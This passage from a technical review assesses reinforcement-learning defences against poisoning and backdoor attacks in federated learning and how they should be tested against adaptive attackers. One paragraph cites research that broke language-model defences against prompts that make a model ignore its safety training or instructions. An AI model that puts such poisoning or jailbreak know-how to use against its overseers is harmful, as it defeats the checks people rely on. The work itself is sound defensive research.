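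However, neither attack is very hard to defend against. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust alone reached an accuracy of 0.714 with no attack, 0.707 under LMP and 0.683 under IPM, without training on any attack. The trimmed mean, which the policy controls, fell further under LMP, from 0.709 to 0.622. A policy with poor settings would therefore have lost some accuracy, but a good result under LMP doesn't require much generalisation.

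Li and colleagues also tested meta-SG against two adaptive attacks that it hadn't met. These are the accuracies on MNIST after 250 rounds:

| Attack | In training? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RL attack with three settings | Yes | 0.865 |
| Adaptive LMP | No | 0.869 |
| RL attack with one setting | No | 0.872 |

They find it interesting that the policy did even better against the unseen attacks. This is to be expected for the RL attack with one setting, which is a restricted version of the training attack. The attackers adjust only a scaling factor, so at its best it can do no more damage than the full version. The result shows that training on a strong attack also protects against a weaker form of it, which is useful but isn't really generalisation.

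Adaptive LMP is a better test because it works differently from the RL attack. It also assumes that attackers see the honest clients' updates in every round. But this comparison didn't test any other defence against it, so it is hard to say how dangerous it was. FedAvg with no attack reached 0.902 in the same number of rounds, so each of the three attacks lowered the result by between three and four points. The differences between the attacks are less than one point and come from one fixed set of random seeds, so their order could easily be due to chance.

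In all these tests, the policy kept training during the first part of the real run, so the attack was soon no longer new to it. The results therefore measure pre-training and adaptation together. The pre-trained policy performed poorly without adaptation, which suggests that adaptation accounted for much of the performance.

### New backdoors

On MNIST, Li and colleagues compared meta-SG with Krum and with CRFL, a fixed defence that clips the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. The table gives backdoor accuracy after 250 rounds, so lower is better:

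| Attack | In meta-SG's training? | Krum | CRFL | Meta-SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFL | No | 0.826 | 0.425 | 0.009 |
| DBA | No | 0.439 | 0.215 | 0.226 |
| BRL | Yes | 0.990 | 0.899 | 0.210 |

Meta-SG nearly eliminated the effect of the BFL attack without having trained on it. Against DBA it did no better than CRFL, and the backdoor still worked on more than a fifth of triggered inputs. The comparison leaves out accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show how the three defences affected it.

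#### Unknown triggers and labels

In a more realistic setting, the server doesn't know the trigger or the attackers' target label. Li and colleagues studied this setting on CIFAR-10 with the BRL attack. As a reference, they first gave the server both and let it train on the clients' real data. The policy then removed the backdoor and kept accuracy on ordinary inputs high. They describe this result as an upper limit that may not be achievable in practice.

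In the next test, the server knew the target label but not the trigger. It trained on triggers it generated itself, while the real attackers used a fixed pattern. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked on nearly 50% of triggered inputs.

The wrong trigger probably matters so much because it distorts the reward, even though the policy's three settings are not specific to any trigger. If the server measures backdoor accuracy with its own triggers, it can record a low figure while the real trigger still works, and the reward then gives no signal to tighten the defence during adaptation.

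In another test the server knew the trigger but not the target label. It had trained against attacks aimed at all ten labels, so strictly speaking the attack was not new. The defence was still unstable, because the policy sometimes guarded against the wrong label even after adaptation.

Li and colleagues addressed this by inferring the missing information during the real run, using gradient inversion and a search for likely triggers. This made the defence more stable when the label was uncertain. When the trigger was unknown, they reported a reduction of nearly 70% in the backdoor's impact, but the baseline is unclear. The backdoor still worked on about 15% of triggered inputs if the baseline was the 50% success rate that remained without inference, or about 30% if it was a backdoor that always works. In each test, they withheld only the trigger or only the label, whereas a real server would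 normally know neither.

#### Moving the trigger

Wan and Chen found that a much smaller change could defeat a learned defence. Their server starts with the median of the updates as its estimate of the honest mean. The network gives each client a score sᵢ between −1 and 1 for how well its update agrees with the estimate, concentrating on the parts of the model that attacks tend to alter. The client's weight is then

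wᵢ = exp(10 · sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(10 · sⱼ)

A client that scores 0.2 lower than another gets about a seventh of the other's weight. The server sets any weight below half of an equal share to zero, uses the weighted average as its new estimate, and repeats the process.

The trigger used in training was 12 red pixels in the top-left corner of CIFAR-10 images. When one to four of the ten clients were malicious, this backdoor worked on at most 13% of triggered inputs with the defence, compared with 57% to 91% under FedAvg. Wan and Chen then moved the pixels or widened the gaps between them. The defence still worked against one or two malicious clients, but not reliably against three or four.

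They suggest that a new trigger changes the updates in slightly different places. A single client with this pattern still looks unusual, but when four have it, the network can't distinguish them from honest clients whose images have an object in that corner. Even the successes may slightly overstate how well the policy works, because the backdoor was generally weaker when the trigger was further from the corner.

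The proposed solution is to retrain the network whenever a new attack appears and distribute it like a security patch. This is sensible, but it only helps after somebody has noticed the attack, and backdoors are difficult to notice.

### Wrong guesses about attackers and data

An operator can also misjudge how many clients are malicious or how much clients' data differ. Li and colleagues tested meta-RL under such errors, and it beat Krum and the clipped median at every share of malicious clients and level of data skew they tried. They fixed the initial model and random seeds in all their experiments except these.

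But the policy had trained on all of these values, so the tests show only that one policy can handle a wide range of values when the operator's training range includes them. To find out what happens outside that range, the operator could train with shares of up to 20% and test at 40%. The policy might then trim too few values, which is more dangerous than trimming too many.

Wan and Chen tested outside their training range by applying a network trained with ten clients to a system with 100 clients and, in a separate test, to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In both cases the defence transferred better when the share of malicious clients was low.

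Data skew is also worth testing outside the training range, because it can change the results a great deal. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, trained a policy that raises, lowers or keeps each client's trust score in every round. When the skew on CIFAR-10 went from moderate to severe, accuracy fell from an average of 61% to 46%, and the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked rose from 41% to 61%.

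### The generalisation bound

Li and colleagues support their claim about unseen attacks with a theorem, Proposition 1. Let V_avg be the average total reward under the m training attacks, and V_new the total reward under a new attack, both after one step of adaptation from the same starting policy. Then

|V_new − V_avg| ≤ (2ηG²/m) · Σᵢ TV(d_new, dᵢ) + (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) · TV(d_new, d_avg)

Here dᵢ is the probability distribution over whole training runs under attack i, leaving out the policy's own choices, and d_avg is the average of these distributions. H is the number of rounds, γ the discount factor, η the size of the adaptation step and G the maximum length of the gradient.

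Total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a single observation is always enough to tell them apart.

The sum over the training attacks accounts for the policy adapting differently because it observes a different run, and the other term for the same adapted policy earning a different reward under a different attack. Li and colleagues state the result under the assumptions of their convergence theorem, but the proof uses only bounds on gradients and rewards, so the problems with that theorem don't affect this result.

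The bound makes intuitive sense, since a new attack that resembles the training attacks should produce similar results. The difficulty is that it measures resemblance over a whole run. Suppose a new attack is identical to the only training attack except that, in each round, it has a 1% chance of sending an update that the training attack would never send. The total variation distance for one round is 0.01. Over 200 rounds, the chance of at least one such update is

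1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

so the distance for the run is 0.87. Over the 500 rounds of a simulated CIFAR-10 run, it is 0.99.

The factor multiplying this distance is also large. With γ = 0.99 and H = 200, it is (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 87, which is the highest total reward a policy could earn if each round's reward were between 0 and 1. The bound therefore allows the total reward to change by 0.87 × 87, or about 75, before adding the adaptation term. It guarantees a change of no more than 5% of the maximum only if the two attacks differ in at most about one round in 3,900.

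Once attacks are easy to tell apart, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the change is no greater than the largest change possible. Two attacks can be this far apart while doing almost the same harm. For example, Li and colleagues run IPM with a scaling factor of 2. If neither version adds randomness, an attacker who uses 2.01 never sends quite the same update, so the distance is 1, although the difference would barely affect the shared model.

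The bound can be loose even for an attack in the attack set, because it depends on the distance between that attack and the set's average. With five training attacks that are easy to tell apart, this distance is 0.8 for each attack.

The bound also ignores the strength of the training attacks, which seems to matter more than their similarity to the new attack. Total variation distance is symmetric, so if each attack set contained only one attack, the bound would be the same for training on RL and testing on LMP as for the reverse. In the tests, however, policies trained on learned attacks handled LMP well, while a policy trained on LMP and other published attacks struggled against RL.

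It also assumes that each attack policy is fixed, so it doesn't cover attackers who respond to the defence. It requires bounded rewards too, but the reward in this system is the negative of the model's loss and so has no lower limit. An operator could fix this by capping the loss. The other problems are harder to fix, so the claim about needing only a rough estimate of attacks has to depend on experiments.

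### What a convincing test would need

Raj P V and colleagues note that studies of robust federated learning use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attack settings and measures, which makes defences hard to compare. For learned policies, the choice of which attacks to leave out of training adds another difference.

The most informative test would leave out a whole family of attacks. IPM attacks that differ only in their scaling factor belong to one family, and LMP and its adaptive version belong to another. The designer trains a policy on every family except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each family. Six families would take about four months on one machine, based on the earlier estimate of about 20 days of simulation for a CIFAR-10 policy, though several machines could share the work.

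At least one of these tests should use an attack whose aim differs from those seen in training. Wan and Chen provide a template. They trained one version of their network on backdoors, one on attackers who reverse their updates, and one on both. Each result should also be compared with a well-tuned fixed defence, a policy trained on the attack, and FedAvg, to show that the attack does damage.

The fixed defence needs careful tuning because a weak one can make any policy look good by comparison. Pan and colleagues reported that FLTrust with neuron clipping failed against a mixture of IPM and BFL on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues later used the same defence with a hand-tuned clipping range and the same shares of malicious clients, and it reached an accuracy of 0.68 and a backdoor accuracy of only 0.03.

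Finding attacks to leave out of training has become easier. Li and colleagues found very few adaptive attacks with usable open-source code. *ByzFL* (2025) now provides a library that includes IPM, label flipping, reversed updates and A Little Is Enough, an attack that stays close to the honest updates. The library can also tune an attack to push the server's result as far as possible from the honest mean. *SoK* (2025) provides a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences.

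Designers could also separate attacks by date, freezing the policy and its training procedure and then testing the policy on attacks published later, such as those in *XFED* or Fed-ADR. This prevents them from choosing a convenient attack to leave out. It also prevents them from choosing inputs, settings or rewards that suit the test attacks, which they might do if they knew those attacks, even without training the policy on them.

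Testing a policy on unseen attacks requires an exact record of the attacks used in training. Li and colleagues give three different lists of the defences that their RL attackers first trained against. One has five entries, including norm clipping, another has four, and the third has only Krum and the clipped median, so an outsider can't be sure which attacks the policy's training included.

#### Repeated runs and worst cases

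Palit's results show why one run isn't enough. A single run reached 65.3% accuracy, but five runs with the same settings averaged 61.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. With that much variation, the difference in average accuracy between two defences would have a standard error of about 2.6 points even after five independent runs of each. Several reported advantages of learned policies are smaller than this. Using the same clients and data order for both defences reduces the noise, but the test still needs to be repeated with different clients and data orders, and with several policies trained from different random starts.

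Researchers should also report accuracy and backdoor success together. In the same experiments, a policy trained with a different learning algorithm had a lower average backdoor success than Palit's main policy, 27% against 41%. But the model it defended was right on only 16% of ordinary inputs, and its backdoor success had a standard deviation of 27 points.

Evaluations should report the worst case alongside any average over attacks. Meta-SG's backdoor accuracy on MNIST averaged 0.12 across the two unseen backdoors but was 0.23 under DBA. The worst result tends to get worse as the number of runs increases, so every defence should have the same number of runs.

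Realistic test conditions also matter because Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks do little damage when few clients are malicious. Tests with 20% malicious clients help find a policy's limits, but an operator of a large phone network also needs to know whether the policy reduces accuracy more than the attacks would.

#### Recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 meet some of these standards, but the main ones don't combine repeated runs with an attack family left out of training. Palit used five random seeds but considered only backdoors with a stamped trigger. Parsa and colleagues also repeated their runs and report the spread. It ranges from under half a point to more than four points where the model hasn't collapsed completely.

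Das and Sen write that FedAOT stays robust in "previously unseen scenarios". FedAOT learns its weights during the real run, without a set of training attacks, so every attack is new to it. FedLAW, from Parsa and colleagues, and FedStrategist, from Haque and colleagues, also learn this way. For these methods, testing on unseen attacks means testing on attacks the designers didn't use when choosing settings. FedAOT's label-shifting tests are too narrow to support a general claim of robustness.

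#### Larger models and language

The meta-Stackelberg experiments use two datasets of small images, and Li and colleagues leave language tasks and large generative models to future work. Their policy takes the last two hidden layers of a particular network as input, so a different network would normally require a new policy.

Wan and Chen included one language task, in which ten clients trained a small network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Most defences deteriorated quickly as the number of malicious clients rose, and some did worse than FedAvg. Wan and Chen suggest that including one more honest client mattered more in this task than excluding a malicious one. If so, a policy that had learned on images to exclude clients readily could do harm on text even if it recognised the attack. Wan and Chen's network was the only defence that still worked when four of the ten clients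 reversed their updates, but it had trained on attacks of that kind.

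## Testing the policy against an attacker who knows it

Most of the attacks in the unseen-attack tests were new to the policy but were not designed to defeat it. A determined attacker could obtain a copy of the policy, or train a similar one from published code, and then search for updates that it handles badly. Experience with other kinds of defence suggests that designers often underestimate such attackers.

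The best-known evidence from such tests concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences. The designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, but those attacks were too weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem with language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where they broke 12 defences against prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training or its instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original tests had found success rates near zero.

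Designers of a learned defence policy face the same difficulty because they have to invent strong attacks on their own work. The policy shouldn't be considered secure until someone has tried hard to break the finished version.

### Misleading the policy's measurements

Every policy bases its decisions on measurements that clients can influence. For example, the stealth attack in FedStrategist matched the length of honest updates, which made one of the policy's three measurements useless.

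The meta-Stackelberg policy takes the last two hidden layers of the shared model as input. Clients can see these layers, so attackers can try to steer the policy through their updates. They could also concentrate on earlier layers, which the policy doesn't observe.

AdaAggRL judges clients mainly by how stable their data appear to be. Wang and colleagues found that clients running the RL attack already looked quite similar to the average client, because the attackers had estimated the overall data distribution to build their simulator. Their data were still less stable than honest clients' data, but the attack wasn't designed to make them stable. Wang and colleagues didn't test the most relevant attack on their defence, which would optimise its updates while controlling how much the implied data change, but they suggest it as future work.

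Gradual change could also be a problem, because AdaAggRL compares a client's data only with its data from the last time it took part. If the data move by a distance of 0.2 each time, the similarity is always 0.99. After ten steps, the data could be at a distance of 2 from where they started, which would score only 0.45 in a direct comparison. The comparisons with the average client might reveal the drift if most sampled clients are honest.

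### Influencing the reward

If a policy keeps learning during the real run, an attacker can also mislead it by corrupting its rewards. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes earlier work in which altered rewards led standard bandit algorithms to choose a worse option. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a case close to online adaptation, where the policy's original training is clean and attackers corrupt only the rewards it receives after deployment. Because this attack targets the learning procedure, a well-trained starting policy isn't enough protection. The proposed remedy is to train the model to learn reliably from corrupted rewards.

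Malicious clients also contribute to the reconstructed images that the meta-Stackelberg server uses to estimate its reward. The server searches for artificial trigger patterns, but edge-case attacks, which Li and colleagues leave to future work, target rare natural inputs and don't need a trigger. The search may therefore find nothing, and the estimated reward wouldn't fall.

FedStrategist and TARS measure accuracy on the server's own validation data, which clients can't alter. But attackers still decide when to attack. If they hold back when they expect the server to use FedAvg and attack when they expect it to use the median, FedAvg's rewards will make it look more robust than it is. The server will then learn to prefer the weaker rule, even though it measured every reward correctly. FedStrategist makes this harder by choosing a rule only after the updates arrive, so attackers have to predict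 the choice.

### Behaving well and then changing

Palit criticises defences such as FLTrust for judging each round separately with a fixed similarity measure, which adaptive attackers can exploit. Palit's policy instead accumulates evidence about each client over many rounds. This helps identify clients whose individual updates look only slightly suspicious, but it also gives malicious clients a reason to behave well at first.

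How much attackers gain by behaving honestly at first depends on whether the server's model allows honest clients to turn malicious. Suppose honest clients pass a check in 90% of rounds and attacking clients pass in 50%. If the server starts with even odds and assumes that clients never change, 20 passes in a row raise the odds that a client is honest to more than 100,000 to 1. The client must then fail eight times in a row before the odds favour it being malicious. If the server instead assumes a 1% chance per round that an honest client turns malicious, three failures are enough.

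AdaAggRL's count of bad behaviour never falls below zero, so clients can't build up credit. However, each round a client passes cancels one it failed. If a client alternates between passing and failing, the server excludes it from the rounds it fails and gives it full weight in the rounds it passes.

Attackers can use a similar tactic against the meta-Stackelberg policy by waiting until it stops adapting. *SecureDFL* (2026), a framework that also uses reinforcement learning, reports reducing attack success by up to 98.5%. The current limits it reports include clients that collude to manipulate trust and fully adaptive, multi-stage attacks.

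### Which version did the test attackers train against?

A test against an informed attacker should let the attacker train last, because that is the order in a real deployment. The main experiments don't do this:

| System | Attacks in the tests | Did the attackers train against the final defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Stackelberg | RL and BRL, among others | No, against the policy before it adapted |
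| AdaAggRL | RL, among others | No, against a temporary version |
| FedStrategist | Enlarged updates, with and without matching honest lengths | No |
| TARS | Label flipping and random noise | No |
| Palit's policy | Backdoors with a stamped trigger | No |
| Wan and Chen's network | Backdoors and reversed updates | No |
| FedBBA | Backdoors with an adjustable share of poisoned data | Yes, but they could adjust only that share |

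The small game used earlier to compare training objectives shows why it matters who trains last. A server that trains against attack 1 learns rule A, which scores 0.90. If the attackers then retrain, they switch to attack 2, and A's score falls to 0.30. The server can respond with rule B, which scores 0.80 until the attackers return to attack 1 and reduce it to 0.40. This cycle can continue indefinitely as long as the server settles on a single rule. Designers who stop after the server's turn will see a high score every time.

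#### The meta-Stackelberg "near-immunity" result

Li and colleagues report that meta-SG shows "near-immunity" to the RL attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the same kind of attack easily compromised Krum. They trained each attacker before round 0 against the defence it would face. Krum stayed the same throughout the run, so its attacker had trained against the exact defence it faced. Meta-SG's policy adapted during the run, and Li and colleagues describe no further training for its attacker. That attacker still responded to the current state of the shared model, but it had learned its responses against the initial policy.

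The result therefore supports the narrower claim that adaptation can protect the server from an attack prepared against its starting policy. That protection would be useful if attackers had stolen the initial policy but couldn't follow its later changes. The result doesn't show what would happen if the attackers kept training, or if they trained in a simulator that included the server's adaptation. Once the policy had stopped adapting, they would have plenty of time to train against it.

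The CIFAR-10 backdoor tests used the same procedure, with BRL attackers that had trained against the initial policy. In the MNIST tests, BRL's backdoor accuracy was 0.210 under meta-SG, 0.990 under Krum and 0.899 under CRFL. The attackers facing meta-SG in these tests had presumably also trained against the initial policy, though Li and colleagues don't specify this.

Against the fixed defences, BRL did much more damage than the standard attacks. Under meta-SG, however, it did slightly less damage than DBA, which was not trained against the policy but had more malicious clients. This may be because meta-SG leaves little for attackers to exploit, or because BRL lost its advantage when the policy changed. Retraining the attackers against the adapted policy would show which.

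#### AdaAggRL's training order

According to their appendix, Wang and colleagues prepared the RL test in this order:

1. They trained the attackers against other defences.
2. They trained a temporary defence policy against those attackers.
3. They retrained the attackers against the temporary policy.
4. They trained the final defence against the retrained attackers and tested it on them.

Wang and colleagues write that AdaAggRL still detected malicious behaviour even though the attackers knew that the server used a defence based on reinforcement learning. But the attackers had trained only against the temporary version, while the final version had trained on the same attack used to test it. AdaAggRL's large lead over fixed rules under the RL attack therefore shows that it can learn to stop a strong attack it has already trained on. To test it against attackers who know it, Wang and colleagues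 would need to retrain the attackers against the final version and leave that version unchanged. Their code is public, so other researchers could also do this.

### What a regret bound guarantees

Bandit algorithms are another way to deal with adaptive attackers, because some have guarantees that hold however the attackers behave. These guarantees limit regret, the difference between the total reward the server could have received from the best fixed choice and the total it actually received.

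Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, apply this idea to a reinforcement-learning agent whose rewards an attacker alters. In each round, the attacker chooses how strongly to alter them and the defender chooses a defence parameter θₜ. The defender uses this parameter to compute a policy from the altered rewards, then learns how well the policy scores on the true ones. After the round, the attacker sees the parameter and the probabilities that the defender used to choose it. If scoreₜ(θ) is the score that parameter θ would have earned against the attack in round t, the regret over T rounds is

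max over θ of Σₜ scoreₜ(θ) − E[Σₜ scoreₜ(θₜ)]

The comparison is with the best single parameter in hindsight, which the defender could have chosen only by knowing all the attacks in advance.

Their algorithm, Exp3-DARP, chooses parameters at random and gradually raises the probability of those that have scored well. It uses a standard bandit method called Exp3, which divides each observed score by the probability of the choice that produced it. For example, a score of 0.6 from a parameter with a probability of 0.1 counts as 6. This compensates for the defender trying that parameter in only a tenth of rounds. With D possible parameters, the regret is at most of the order of

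√(T · D · ln D)

The total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Nika and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate in the worst case, even if the defender sees the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round. With this information, better rates are possible when the true rewards come from a fixed distribution.

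Federated training may be too short to benefit much. With 20 possible parameters and 500 rounds, the formula gives about 173, or 0.35 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring a constant factor. With 10,000 rounds, as in one of Nika and colleagues' experiments, it gives 0.08 per round.

The defender must also know what kind of attack to expect, though not how strong it will be. Nika and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, regret can grow in proportion to T if the attacker switches between attack methods. This is a serious limitation for a server that doesn't know which attack it faces.

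#### Low regret and the final model

Low regret doesn't guarantee a good federated model, because the best fixed choice may be poor. A server choosing among the four rules that failed against the RL attack on CIFAR-10 could have zero regret and still end up with a useless model.

Nika and colleagues' problem also starts afresh each round, whereas damage to a federated model carries over into later rounds. If the policy tries FedAvg once during an attack, the regret formula counts a single bad round, even if that round undoes much of the earlier training. Exp3 keeps trying every option occasionally, so it could try FedAvg during an attack near the end of training.

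Regret also assumes that the attacks would have been the same whatever the server did. If the server had used the best fixed parameter throughout, an adaptive attacker might have learned to defeat it.

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) offers a similar guarantee for reinforcement-learning agents that may face strong attacks, weak attacks or none. The agent starts with several trained policies and adjusts the weight it gives each one based on the rewards it observes. This approach could make a defence less cautious when attacks are weak, but it still depends on reliable rewards.

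#### Good results against a weak attack

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, show how misleading the attacks that actually occur can be. They study teams of agents in which some hidden members may replace their assigned actions. They define security regret by comparing the result that each policy guarantees under its worst possible attack with the best result that any policy could guarantee. It has two parts:

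security regret = return regret + response gap

Return regret is the difference between the best possible guarantee and the results under the attacks that occurred. The response gap is the difference between those results and the worst results attackers could have caused against the same policies.

A simple example shows why observing results isn't enough. Suppose a server chooses between defences A and B, and both score 1 against the current attack. One of them would score 0 against a stronger attack, but the attackers never use that attack, so the server can't tell which defence is vulnerable. If it uses A in 30% of rounds, its security regret is 0.3 per round if A is the vulnerable one and 0.7 if B is. However the server divides its rounds, at least one of these two figures is 0.5 or more, although its return regret is zero. Sun and Wang prove a result of this kind for any learning algorithm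 and any number of rounds.

Their learning algorithm has low security regret if the attackers always use nearly the most damaging attack available. The same problem arises in federated learning, where an operator who sees high accuracy throughout deployment may have a secure policy or may not have met a good attacker.

### Planning for the attacker's response

A defender can also choose its defences by calculating how the attacker would respond. *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) does this for systems in which clients jointly train a reinforcement-learning policy. Its method, FRL-CDPS, selects which clients to protect when the budget doesn't cover all of them.

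Ambreth and colleagues model the choice of which clients to protect as a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a protection strategy, and the attacker then gathers imperfect information about which clients are protected, updates its beliefs and chooses its targets. Finding the defender's best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They search all feasible strategies in small systems and use random sampling to compare candidate strategies in larger ones.

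FRL-CDPS consistently outperformed choosing clients at random or with two bandit methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole and moving two kinds of robot. It also worked well alongside two defences on the server.

Unlike the meta-Stackelberg training, the method for calculating the attacker's response is guaranteed to find an attack worth at least half as much to the attacker as the best one. The defender therefore knows that the best attack could be worth up to twice as much as the calculated one, but no more. The guarantee applies only to attackers who fit the model, and FRL-CDPS protects clients, so this calculation doesn't replace a test of the server's aggregation policy.

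### What an adaptive test should include

The designers should finalise the whole defence, including the reward estimate and the rules for online adaptation, before the attackers start training. The attackers then need a simulator in which the server adapts as it would in a real run, so that they can learn to mislead the adaptation or wait until it stops. They should aim to damage the final model, since an attack that looks harmless at first may do more damage later.

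The test should also include attacks designed for the particular defence. AdaAggRL should face attackers who keep their apparent data stable, a policy with trust scores should face clients that behave well before they attack, and a bandit should face attackers who time their attacks to distort its rewards. Each attacker should be able to give its malicious clients different roles, which the attackers in the meta-Stackelberg experiments couldn't do.

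A failed attack is informative only if the attackers had a fair chance of success. Researchers can train the attackers several times from different starting points and report how the damage grows with more training. If the damage is still growing when training stops, the test is unfinished. The trained attack should also do at least as much damage as a standard attack with the same number of malicious clients. If it doesn't, the attackers probably need more training.

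Researchers should state what the attackers know, because this can change which defence is best. Sun and Wang show that, in their setting, randomising brings no benefit if attackers see the team's planned action before responding, but can be essential if they don't. For federated learning, one test could give attackers the exact policy, and another could give them only the code, so they must train their own copy. In both tests, the server can keep its random draws secret.

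Testing a finished policy takes less computation than training one, because only the attackers have to learn. At 3.5 seconds per round, 100 simulated CIFAR-10 runs of 500 rounds would take about two days on one machine, compared with about 20 days for training the policy. Designers of fixed rules already run such tests, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did for their divide-and-conquer rule.
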